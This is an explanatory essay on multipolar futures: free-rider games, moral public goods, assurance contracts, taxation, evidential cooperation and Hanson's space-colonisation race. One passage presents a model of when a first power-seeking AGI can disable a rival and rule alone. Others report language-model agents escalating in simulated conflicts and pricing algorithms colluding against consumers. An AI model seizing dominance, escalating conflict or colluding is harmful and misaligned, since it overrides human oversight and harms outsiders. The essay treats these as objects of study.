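# When many powerful agents must cooperate to create value, and some do not

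## A world of many powerful agents and the ways cooperation fails

A multipolar scenario is a future in which several or many agents hold real power and none of them can dictate to the rest. The agents may be states, companies, AI systems or the people who own those systems. Scholars of international relations use "multipolar" for a world with more than two centres of power, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied it to advanced AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. On the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, *Multipolar Scenarios* by Raemon and Dakara defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

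Many of the best outcomes available to agents in such a world, such as lasting peace, require joint action. But an agent can often do better by leaving the work to others or by taking a common resource before its rivals do, and there is no higher authority to stop it. Economists and philosophers studied this problem long before anyone worried about AI. An agent defects when it could cooperate but instead acts for its own gain in a way that lowers what the group gets. How much the agents lose through defection depends on the kind of good at stake and how many defectors it can withstand.

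### One power or many

The opposite of a multipolar world is a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that no one else could thwart. A shared moral code could also create a singleton. If enough agents adopted a code whose followers favour one another, the rest might find it in their interest to join, and the code could unite the world. On this definition, powers that became good enough at acting together would no longer form a multipolar world, however many of them there were.

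A singleton could solve coordination problems that may defeat independent powers. Bostrom's examples include arms races and a scramble to colonise space. But a bad singleton ruins the whole civilisation. When one state among many wrecks its economy, rivals can overtake it, its people can emigrate, and ideas from better-run places can reach it. These remedies aren't available under a singleton, because it has no rivals or neighbours.

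Bostrom thought in 2005 that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have been merging into larger units since hunter-gatherer bands, and partly because one group might gain a decisive technological lead. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have tried to make the idea of a decisive lead precise. They ask how likely it is that, if at least one power-seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system with broad abilities at or above the human level) comes to exist, a single one becomes dominant. They call this the polarity problem.

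Their simplest model turns on three lengths of time: how long an attack takes to prepare (AT), how long a defence takes (DT), and how far the second system lags behind the first (LT). The first system disables the second, and rules alone, whenever

AT < LT + DT.

The attacker has the head start, so a defender that prepares exactly as fast still loses. Otherwise, the chance of a single power depends almost entirely on the inputs. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single power is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the chance is about 0.3%.

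More contenders make a multipolar outcome more likely, because a would-be ruler must satisfy the inequality against every rival while splitting its resources among the attacks. A system that is unsure whether it is ahead also has to fear that another will strike first, which makes defence a better use of its time. The model leaves out bargaining, which is a large omission. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the omission by arguing that a leader would still profit from attacking after the laggard had made its concessions. They concede that the leader might keep its word if there were enough to gain from trade, and that this would favour a multipolar outcome.

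Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how a country could become the single dominant power without conquest, through economic growth. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But if AI systems and robots do most of the work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, and growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. The larger economy then pulls ahead. Trade weakens the argument because the other countries can form a bloc, and the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. Copying weakens it more because followers can adopt technologies that the leader had to discover. The paper tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

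Rivals might also act before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which takes seriously the chance that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government, notes that other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts for making computer chips, until the leader shared its AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives espionage and independent discovery as further reasons why the leader might not end up with all the power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls the technical possibility of a decisive and permanent advantage "deeply uncertain", which seems about right. A lasting multipolar world is likely enough to be worth understanding, and even a singleton would have to emerge from today's world of many powers.

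### Ten agents and a common good

Economists call a good public if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can shut others out (Reiss 2021, *Public Goods*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). National defence is the standard example. It is also hard to shut others out of a common-pool resource, such as fish in the sea, but each unit taken leaves less for the rest. Free riding is enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. The temptation to free ride is the same when agents value the mere existence of something for moral reasons, whoever provides it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone, though every agent may dislike the outcome.

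Suppose each of ten agents can contribute 1. Each contribution produces a benefit of 3, which all ten share equally, so each agent gets 0.3 from it. If all contribute, each receives 3 and nets 2. If one defects, it saves 1 and loses only 0.3, so it nets 2.7, while the other nine net 1.7 each. Defecting is better for an agent however many others contribute, because a contributor always gives up 1 and gets back 0.3. The only equilibrium is therefore that nobody contributes and everybody gets nothing. Game theorists call this a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

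If the sums stay the same but the full benefit of 30 appears only when all ten pay, a lone defector gets 0 and leaves the other nine at −1. It would have had 2 by paying, so it has no reason to defect when the rest pay, and universal payment becomes an equilibrium. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, since a lone payer loses its 1 and gets nothing in return.

Many goods fall between these two rules and need enough contributors, but not everyone. Suppose the benefit of 30 appears only if at least seven of the ten agents contribute. Having all ten contribute is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could keep its 1 and still collect 3. Having exactly seven contribute is an equilibrium, because the good would vanish if any of the seven pulled out, and the other three already benefit without contributing. The remaining conflict is over which three agents get to free ride.

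| Rule | Each agent's net gain if all pay | Net gain if one defects (defector / each of the others) | Group total if one defects | Best reply when the other nine pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment adds 3 | 2 | 2.7 / 1.7 | 18 | Defect |
| 30 if seven or more pay | 2 | 3 / 2 | 21 | Defect |
| 30 only if all ten pay | 2 | 0 / −1 | −9 | Pay |

A single defector does the most damage when all ten agents must pay. If every payment adds something, one defector reduces the group's total gain from 20 to 18. If seven payers are enough, the tenth payment adds nothing. If all ten must pay, one defector turns a gain of 20 into a loss of 9. Requiring all ten to pay gives agents that want the good a reason to pay, but an agent will not pay if it does not care about the good or can earn more than 2 by spoiling it.

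Cooperation also depends on trust. Under the all-ten rule, a willing agent should contribute only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that all nine others will. If the others decide independently, it must be about 89% confident in each of them. With a thousand agents and the same individual stakes, it must be 99.9% confident in each.

*The Free Rider Problem* (Cullity 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a passage from David Hume's *Treatise* (1739–40) in which two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could never manage it, since each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the others. The neighbours' situation resembles the all-ten rule, while the thousand seem more like agents whose contributions each add a little. Larger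 groups make cooperation harder in both settings, either because each agent's own share matters less or, where every share is necessary, because it is harder to believe that everyone will contribute.

Protecting a good that any one agent can spoil often requires restraint rather than contributions. Safety from engineered plagues, for example, requires every agent to refrain from releasing one. This bears on an argument for preferring many powerful agents to one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single ruler would then have a one in ten chance of being friendly, whereas a tenth of a large population would be friendly and could advocate for humans and join coalitions on their behalf. They tentatively prefer the large population, but allow that persistent warfare among the AGIs could make it the worse option. It could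 also be worse without war, because the friendly tenth can add to goods that grow with each contribution but cannot, by its own restraint, protect a good that any of the other AGIs can spoil.

### Never made, used up or destroyed

A group can lose value by never producing it, by using it up in a race, or by destroying it in conflict. The first kind of loss is easy to miss because it leaves nothing to observe. Cullity points out that when nobody contributes, the group has a free rider problem but no free riders, since there is no good to free ride on.

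The best-known account of a resource used up in a race is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", from 1968. When everyone may take freely from a limited stock, each taker keeps the whole gain from taking more but bears only a fraction of the damage, so the stock runs out. Hardin's later restatement for Econlib, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, splits the decline into two stages. First, someone without scruples takes more and gets ahead. Then some of the scrupulous see that they are losing out, abandon their restraint and rush to take their share before competitors do. If that is right, a group's restraint can look stable simply because nobody has broken it yet. Races to build a dangerous technology are similar, except that the racers use up safety.

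Hardin's restatement is also narrower than the slogan, since it predicts only that an *unmanaged* commons "inevitably ends in ruin". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied commons that their users managed. Her *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), the published version of a Nobel lecture, reports that isolated and anonymous people in laboratory experiments took too much from a common pool. Letting them talk reduced the overharvesting and raised their joint earnings, which game theory had not predicted. Large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world also provided evidence against the presumption that governments always look after such resources better than the users do.

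Ostrom's later work, as Cullity summarises it, gives six conditions under which users tend to succeed:

- They have reliable information about the costs and benefits of different actions.
- Each sees the resource as important to its own aims.
- Each cares about a reputation for returning good faith.
- They can communicate.
- They can monitor and punish one another informally, and think it proper to do so.
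- They have leaders and social capital built on earlier successes.

Small groups with a strong common identity meet these conditions more easily. It is hard to say how far this applies to great powers. A dozen of them are few enough to talk and to watch each other, but punishing one would be harder. The powers of a multipolar world also, by definition, have no state above them, unlike the Nepalese irrigators. Ostrom held that global solutions were possible but would probably work well only if they built on national, regional and local efforts.

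The same gap already exists on a smaller scale. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes between AI agents controlled by one organisation, agents under rules that several organisations have agreed, and agents in open environments with no central authority. The looser the shared governance, the less any one organisation can do alone about failures that arise between agents.

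Destruction in conflict is more puzzling, because a bargain could spare both sides the losses of fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take their explanation from the political scientist James Fearon. Bargaining can fail because each side has private information, about its strength for example, and a reason to misrepresent it. It can also fail because a side that would profit from breaking a bargain later cannot credibly promise now to keep it.

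### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify failures among AI agents by what the agents want and by whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is a failure to reach a goal the agents fully share. Conflict is any outcome among agents with partly overlapping interests where one could be made better off without making another worse off. This broad definition includes wars and lawsuits, but also the overfishing of a lake where nobody attacked anyone. Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason not to want.

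To illustrate miscoordination, they ran a small experiment. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which cars pull left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, although both were trying to let the vehicle through. As an example of conflict, they cite Rivera and colleagues (2024), who put AI agents in charge of eight imaginary nations. All five language models in that study showed some form of escalation, even when peaceful options were available.

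In these terms, the ten agents whose payments each add a little are in a conflict. Under the all-ten rule, their problem is closer to miscoordination, since a willing agent holds back because it doubts the others will pay. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another, but they warn that more capable agents may produce worse outcomes when their aims conflict.

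Greater capability may also bring more collusion. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted pricing software that adjusts to competitors' prices. In local markets with two sellers, adopting it raised margins over wholesale prices by 28%, at the expense of drivers who had no part in the arrangement.

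## A million galaxy owners and a good they all want

People often want things they will never use, such as an end to poverty in a distant country, and may be just as pleased whoever pays for them. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano named such goods in *Moral public goods* (2020). Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help the poor if everyone else did too. It then examines how much this could matter once people own galaxies.

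Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something all the owners value, such as civilisations of happy people. Forethought calls the first "self-sims" and the second "consensium". Self-sims are an idiosyncratic good, meaning that only one agent, or very few, value them. Consensium is a consensus good, which everyone values at least a little, wherever it exists and whoever makes it. Each owner values a galaxy of self-sims a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium. Their values are also linear, so a second galaxy of either good is worth as much to them as the first.

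Suppose a galaxy of consensium is worth 1 to every owner. An owner acting alone can get 1,000 by making self-sims or 1 by making consensium, so every owner makes self-sims and ends up with 1,000. If they all make consensium instead, there are a million galaxies of it and each owner gets 1,000,000. This is a thousand times better by each owner's own standards, and it doesn't require anyone to become less selfish.

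An owner who breaks the deal while the others keep it gets 1,000 from self-sims and 999,999 from the others' consensium, which is 999 more than by staying in. The gain from defecting is the same however many others contribute, as it was for the ten agents whose contributions each added a little. But contributors do better than they would with no deal as long as there are more than 1,000 of them, so even if 99.8% of the owners defected, the remaining 2,000 would still be better off.

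The gains are unusually large for a moral trade, in which people with different values bargain so that each gets more of what they care about. In a more familiar trade, a galaxy owner who cares about pleasure and another who cares about freedom each adjust their society a little to suit the other. Even if both galaxies ended up nearly perfect by both standards, each owner would have the value of only two galaxies instead of one. A hundredfold gain would require a good that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards. Consensium can produce large gains even if it is worth only a little to each owner, because all of them value it.

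### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought's second example brings in ordinary needs. Ten billion people share a world with $100 trillion, and each has the utility function

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Here x is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on their own self-sims, and g is the total everyone spends on consensium, all in dollars. The square root means that the first dollars spent on basics matter a lot and later ones matter less and less. A dollar spent on self-sims is worth five billion times as much to their owner as a dollar spent on consensium.

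People put each dollar where it adds most. After $x of basics, another dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x), while a dollar of self-sims always adds 0.025. The two are equal when √x = 20, so a person spends the first $400 on basics and the rest on self-sims. A dollar of consensium adds 5 × 10⁻¹², so nobody buys any. A single ruler who owned everything would also spend $400 on basics and the rest of the $100 trillion on self-sims. If the ten billion people have $10,000 each and don't coordinate, each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims.

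Now suppose they agree that whenever one person gives a dollar to consensium, everyone else does too. Each dollar a person gives then brings $10 billion of consensium, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person's utility. This is twice what a dollar of self-sims adds, so nobody buys self-sims. People buy basics only until another dollar of them adds 0.05, which happens when 1/(2√x) = 0.05, or x = 100. Each person therefore spends only $100 on basics and gives the other $9,900 to consensium.

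| Who controls the money | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | $100 trillion, less $400 | $0 |
| Ten billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505, even though each spends three-quarters less on basics. A lone free rider would get 755.

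This deal is much more fragile than the galaxy owners' deal. It needs at least five billion members, because with fewer, a joint dollar returns less than a dollar of self-sims. It therefore fails if more than half defect. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, a follow-up from April 2026, gives the general rule. If people value a unit of the shared good at m times a unit of their own, a deal among N of them is worth making only if N ≥ 1/m. The author's best guess is that m lies between one in a million and 1, with each order of magnitude equally likely. On that guess, adding powerholders makes a deal more likely until there are about a million of them, and does little afterwards. The second example, with m at one in five billion, falls well outside this range, though the February paper calls ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

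### Why voluntary deals may fail

Forethought was at first optimistic that people could fund consensium by contract. Superintelligent AI might make negotiation easy and promises credible, and everyone stands to gain. The obvious tool is an assurance contract, a promise to contribute that binds only if enough others promise too.

A contract could require everyone who cares about consensium to sign. Signing would then be safe, because nobody contributes unless everybody does, and anyone who refused would lose the whole good. But a single refusal voids the contract, and someone may refuse out of perversity or because the contract's designer misjudged what they wanted. Even if each owner had a 99.999% chance of signing, the chance of getting all million signatures would be about one in 22,000.

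A contract that needs only 90% of the signatures can still take effect if some people refuse, but it also encourages free riding. Forethought models a case with 1,000 people who value a dollar of consensium at 1% of a dollar of self-sims. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1 and $900 goes to consensium, which is worth as much to each of the 1,000 people as $9 of self-sims. If fewer sign, nobody pays. Everyone decides at the same time, and payments beyond the 900th add no value.

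One person's signature matters only if exactly 899 of the other 999 people sign. It then turns nothing into a net gain of $8. If 900 or more of the others sign, it wastes a dollar. When everyone follows the same strategy, people sign at random with a probability that makes these two considerations balance:

8 × P(exactly 899 others sign) = P(900 or more others sign).

The solution is a probability of about 89.5%, just short of what the contract requires. The contract goes through only about 33% of the time, although it offers everyone $9 of value for $1.

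Larger groups do better if m stays the same. The deal's value to each person grows in proportion to the size of the group, while the chance of casting the deciding signature falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size. With 100 million people who value consensium at 0.1% of self-sims, the contract offers $90,000 of value for $1 and succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001%, the contract still offers $900 for $1 but almost never succeeds. Forethought reports the probability of success as 0.001%, but its equation gives about 0.1%.

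The model leaves out some better outcomes. It is also an equilibrium for exactly 900 people to sign while the other 100 free ride, as with the seven payers out of ten. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) note that voluntary participation has efficient equilibria when a public good is all-or-nothing. But a thousand people deciding at once have no way to settle which 100 will free ride.

Cleverer contracts don't help much. A dominant assurance contract pays signers a small sum if the deal fails. This makes signing a little more attractive, but people free ride because they hope the deal will *succeed* without them, and in that case the contract pays them nothing extra. If the contract needs everyone's signature, one refusal still makes it fail. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but someone has to supply the matching money, and without taxes it isn't clear who would. Christiano's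 *Distributed public goods provision* (2020) instead suggests a norm of giving 100 times what you would personally gain if the good had 1% more funding. If everyone follows the norm, the good gets the right amount of money. But the norm works only for people who would follow it even when they would gain more by breaking it, and Forethought doubts that social pressure can reach much beyond communities of hundreds or thousands.

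Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, give a more general reason for pessimism. Economists had designed schemes that lead a group to fund the right amount of a public good, but assumed that everyone takes part. Saijo and Yamato let people stay out and enjoy the good anyway. In one example, two people have 3 and 4 units of wealth. Each gets utility x + β ln y from keeping x and having y units of the public good, where β is 2 for the first person and 3 for the second. If both join, they contribute 2 and 3, and the first gets 1 + 2 ln 5, or about 4.22. If the first stays out, the second still contributes 3, and the first gets 3 + 2 ln 3, or about 5.20. The second would also rather stay out if the first joins (6.08 against 5.83).

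However many people have preferences of this form, at least one does better by staying out of any scheme that charges people according to how much they value the good. With two or more people of each type, everyone would rather stay out if all the others join. Saijo and Yamato prove similar results for a wider class of schemes, though they assume that people know one another's preferences. They acknowledge that people have cooperated in laboratory experiments where the theory predicts no cooperation.

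These results still allow some contribution. Furusawa and Konishi (2010), in *Contributing or Free-Riding?*, show that a stable group of contributors always exists in the economies they study, but that it usually provides too little. The galaxy owners could provide very little. Suppose they can join a single pact whose members then do whatever is best for the members. With 1,001 members, each gets 1,001 from consensium, slightly more than the 1,000 they could get from self-sims. If one leaves, the other 1,000 no longer gain by continuing, so nobody leaves. In any larger pact, a member can leave and the rest will still make consensium. The stable pact therefore has 1,001 members, and the other 998,999 galaxies go to self-sims.

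Many small pacts might do better than one big one, though Forethought doesn't discuss this. If the owners split into groups of just over a thousand, each with its own unanimous contract, every signature is decisive within its group and one refusal ruins only a thousandth of the total. Linear values make this possible, because each group's consensium is worth the same whatever the other groups do. But after a refusal, the rest of the group could merge with another group, and an owner who expects this has a reason to refuse. Saijo and Yamato accept that a scheme can work if its designer can cancel the good unless everyone joins, but the designer would then need the power to stop people from producing it on their own.

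Advanced technology may also let an owner who sees a deal coming avoid contributing by altering their own values so that they no longer care about consensium. The designer would leave them out, since they would predictably refuse, and the others would fund the good that the owner originally wanted. But everyone has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody is left to sign. The designer could commit in advance to include everyone who had *ever* cared, so that changing one's values would make the deal fail, but this starts a race between designers and owners to commit first. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a related decline that can happen without anyone choosing it. AI with moral constraints at first helps people cooperate, but it also gives selfish people a material advantage, and as their share of the population grows, support for the technology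 falls. In that model, cooperation can survive if people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained. Galaxy owners don't have this option, because they can't stop a free rider from enjoying the fact that consensium exists.

### A government that can tax

Forethought's preferred answer is for many people to hold power under a government that can tax them and spend the money on consensus goods they vote for. Christiano argued for taxation by imagining a kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about as much about himself as about all the peasants put together. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he values a dollar given to a peasant only a hundredth as much as a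 dollar he keeps. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble and gives it to peasants, each noble values the result ten times as much as the dollar he paid. A noble can therefore consistently vote for the tax and give nothing to charity.

Some readers of *Moral public goods* doubted that real people are like Christiano's nobles. One objected that there may be no people just charitable enough to support redistribution but never charitable enough to give. Another asked why, if donors really wanted poverty to end, countries had made so little effort to coordinate their aid, and suspected that donors mostly want to see themselves as good. This reader later admitted forgetting the World Bank and not knowing about the international 0.7% aid target. The suspicion still matters, because if people give for the satisfaction of having given, they are buying a private good, and a joint deal offers them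 nothing extra.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply to Forethought. They agree that democracies can fund public goods, but think Forethought focuses too much on what voters demand and too little on what leaders need. A leader who depends on a few supporters can buy them off with private favours, but doing this for half the electorate is ruinously expensive, so public goods become the cheapest way for a leader who needs that many votes to stay in power. They see no obvious reason for this to change in the far future.

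Goldstein and Salib's argument works well for the galaxy owners. A leader who taxed all million galaxies and needed half the votes could offer each supporter either two galaxies of self-sims, worth 2,000, or a million galaxies of consensium, worth 1,000,000. But the argument doesn't settle Forethought's second example, in which $99 trillion of consensium is worth 495 to every voter. If the leader instead split the money among a bare majority of five billion, each would get $19,800, which would also be worth 495 if spent on self-sims. The leader has a clear reason to choose the shared good only if the coalition has many more than 1/m members. Goldstein and Salib's own examples of public goods are infrastructure, technical innovations and education, which voters use themselves and probably value far more than distant consensium.

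They also expect AI to lower the transaction costs of bargaining so much that people can negotiate away many of the harms and missed benefits that market prices don't now reflect. Forethought has the stronger case, at least for moral public goods. Easier bargaining helps those who take part, but a free rider gains by staying out. Saijo and Yamato cite work by Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson, who found that once people can choose whether to take part, even very small transaction costs can undermine the efficient outcome.

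A more basic limit on taxation is that a government can tax only those under its authority. Christiano imagines rich countries whose citizens care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Each country acting alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, even though everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%. Taxing a million galaxy owners would require an authority over all of them, which would come close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The owners could still share power widely through votes, but they would no longer be independent. Forethought accepts much of this and warns against a world of millions of independent polities with no way to compel contributions. It also grants that a government makes people pay for goods they don't value and may neglect what a minority wants.

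### When spreading power does not help

The case for spreading power depends heavily on people having linear values, and Forethought gives some reasons to expect that they will. Very rich people will soon satisfy the wants that can be fully satisfied, so any linear wants they have will determine how they spend the rest of their wealth. People with linear values may also accept gambles on distant resources that others decline, and so end up owning most of those resources. But Forethought is very unsure about this, and also tries other utility functions.

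Suppose private and shared goods both have diminishing returns, with u = √x + 0.1√g, where x is one person's private spending and g is total spending on the shared good. Take a hundred people. Under the conditions in Forethought's appendix, the shared good gets 50% of all resources if the hundred coordinate, 1% if one ruler owns everything, and only 0.01% if the hundred have equal shares and don't coordinate. So if coordination is impossible, spreading power reduces spending on the shared good, because a ruler soon runs low on private wants worth satisfying, whereas a hundred people each have their own to satisfy first.

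One ruler can sometimes put more into a shared good than even a coordinated group would. Suppose a hundred people have 1,000 units between them. Each wants one unit of a private good and no more, and values a unit of the shared good at 0.005 of that. If each gave up their private unit, the shared good would grow by 100 units, worth only 0.5 to each person. They therefore satisfy their private wants first and spend the remaining 900 units on the shared good. A ruler with all 1,000 units would keep one and spend 999.

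People may also ignore the price of doing good. Those who learn that a charity achieves far more than they had thought rarely start giving a much larger share of their income. If people set aside fixed shares for private and shared goods, coordination can't shift their spending, because it works by making the shared good cheaper. In that case, the number of people who hold power doesn't matter either. This is probably the most serious doubt about utility functions, because Forethought itself thinks people usually behave this way today.

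A deal also needs a good that people share. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that today's wide agreement on the value of health, wealth and autonomy is weak evidence of shared final values, since these things are useful for almost any goal. And people who do share a good may care more about a narrower one. A nationalist might value national benefit a hundredth as much as self-sims, and consensium a ten-thousandth as much. A deal with a billion compatriots would then multiply the value of the nationalist's spending by 10 million, while a deal with all ten billion people on Earth would multiply it by only 1 million.

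Narrow deals can even undo a broad one that everybody prefers. In an example from Forethought's follow-up, people value national glory 80% as much as copies of themselves, and hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) 11% as much. Ten people from ten countries will agree to make hedonium, which gives each of them 1.1 instead of the 1 they would get from making copies of themselves. With twenty people, two from each country, hedonium from everyone would be worth 2.2 to each. But any two compatriots who switch to national glory get 1.6 from their own resources instead of 0.22, and still benefit from everyone else's hedonium. If every pair does this, they all end up with 1.6 instead of 2.2. Adding people has made the best deal harder to keep, because compatriots can now cooperate with each other to abandon it.

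Even a successful deal might fund the wrong thing, because coordination can move nearly all of people's resources into a good if enough of them care about it even slightly. Forethought imagines people agreeing to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than nothing, or to keep vast regions of space as untouched nature preserves, which it counts as worthless. In either case, it would have been better if they had failed to coordinate and spent the resources on themselves. A deal among humans might also favour human-like minds when other minds could flourish more with the same resources. A shared goal also gives blackmailers something to threaten. Forethought doesn't expect bad goods to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed, but nobody can yet check this judgement about future values.

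### Cooperation without contact

Forethought's second route, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), needs no government or contract. It starts from the idea that the universe, or a multiverse, probably contains huge numbers of agents whom we can never meet or influence. Some of them make decisions much as we do, so our choices are evidence about theirs. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should take such evidence into account when it chooses, even where its choice has no causal effect.

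An owner who makes self-sims learns that similar agents elsewhere are probably making self-sims too. Those are worthless to the owner, except in the rare case where the other agent is an exact copy. An owner who makes consensium learns that similar agents are probably making consensium, and the owner values that wherever it is. The owner's spending on consensium is in effect multiplied by the ratio

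correlated agents who share the owner's consensus values ÷ correlated agents who share the owner's idiosyncratic values.

If the ratio is a million, an owner who values self-sims a thousand times as much as consensium should make consensium, even if nobody else on Earth does. Forethought thinks the ratio could be above 10³⁰. A fuller calculation would weight each agent by how strongly its choice correlates with the owner's, but with so many agents even a 1% correlation could be enough.

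This removes the temptation to free ride, because an owner who picks self-sims must expect the correlated agents to pick them too. It also makes the number of powerholders on Earth matter much less. A world dictator, who would fund no consensium in the $100 trillion example, has the same distant partners as everyone else.

The assumptions are demanding, though. There must be vast numbers of correlated agents, many of them must value the same consensus good, and the owner must accept evidential reasoning. An owner who counts only the effects of an act will keep making self-sims, believing that this choice doesn't change what distant agents do. Researchers at Forethought disagree about how often agents who reason alike also want the same idiosyncratic things, and the ratio shrinks as this becomes more common.

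ECL might improve the choice of which good to produce, since a deal that includes aliens and other unfamiliar minds has to appeal to more than human tastes. But what the civilisations that practise it have in common may mostly be a desire for survival, growth and knowledge, which are useful for nearly any purpose and may have no value in themselves.

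## The race to settle space

In the last case, each of the million owners began with a galaxy. In reality nobody owns the galaxies, and agents able to reach them might race to claim them. Unclaimed space would then be a common-pool resource. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modeled how a long, unregulated race for it might go. He mainly wanted to know whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our part of the universe and left it looking as empty as it does, but the model applies equally well to our descendants.

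### Seeds, colonies and the front

In Hanson's model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases", such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Some of these break down or hit dust on the way. The first seed to land at an oasis owns it. Seeds at the frontier may be travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, and nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis ahead of them. The model assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the colonists are varied and independent enough to try different strategies.

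How fast a line of colonists multiplies depends on

G = R / (C · A).

G is the number of seeds that a colony delivers safely to the next region. R is the amount of resources it has left for seeds after setting up a launch site, C is the amount each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the flight. Waiting longer before launching raises R, and flying farther raises A.

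Suppose a colony waits until it has a million units of resources. Each seed uses one unit, and one in 500,000 survives. G is then 2, so the colonists double in number every generation. Another line could launch as soon as it had 500,000 units. Its G would be 1, so it wouldn't multiply, but it would gain a little time at every stop and eventually reach the empty oases first. Any line with G above 1 can gain speed this way by growing more slowly, but a line with G below 1 dies out. The colonists who travel at the highest speed they can sustain therefore end up at the frontier. They maximise x/T subject to G ≥ 1, where x is the distance between stops and T is the time from one landing to the next. Some colonists may value expansion for its own sake, but this result requires only that a few behave as if they did.

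On average, therefore, exactly one seed from each frontier colony survives to found another, whether the colony launches ten or ten trillion. Because so many seeds are lost, colonies benefit from building tough ones. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million. A million seeds with half the risk per light-year would therefore produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion plain ones, and so would a thousand seeds with a quarter of the risk.

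Most lines eventually have bad luck and fall behind the frontier. Their ancestors won by caring about the frontier, so they try to get back to it. But the best oases are already taken, so they have to stay longer at poorer ones and fall further behind. Even so, there is a limit to how slowly they will let a colony grow before they move on. Few colonists remain in the regions that the frontier has passed.

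### What burns and what is left

Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth, such as asteroids with the right elements and plenty of starlight. They may leave most of the starlight, the mass of the stars and the great clouds of gas, because these take too long to exploit. This is how Hanson reconciles a past wave of colonists with a survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars, which found that matter near each star blocked less than 1% of its light.

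Hanson does not estimate what share of resources the race destroys. The model is compatible with losing half a galaxy or a millionth of one. Besides, much of the loss comes from resources that survive but that nobody stays to use.

That loss might not last either. In a later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson notes that colonists could stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of their resources to people who stay put. Even if only a few remained at rare oases, they could soon repopulate the surrounding region. The race selects only weakly against leaving people behind, so the character of these regions would depend on fairly arbitrary habits of the colonists who first passed through. Since most of the colonised universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier, these habits might matter more than the race. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that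 all his assumptions together fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

### What speed costs

A probe of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The table shows what this means for a journey of a million light-years.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Kinetic energy (multiples of mc²) | Arrival after a light signal (years) |
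|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 111,111 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 10,101 |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 1,001 |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 | 100 |

Going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed multiplies the energy needed by about 3.5 and saves about 9,100 years. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 multiplies it by another 3.3 and saves only 900 years.

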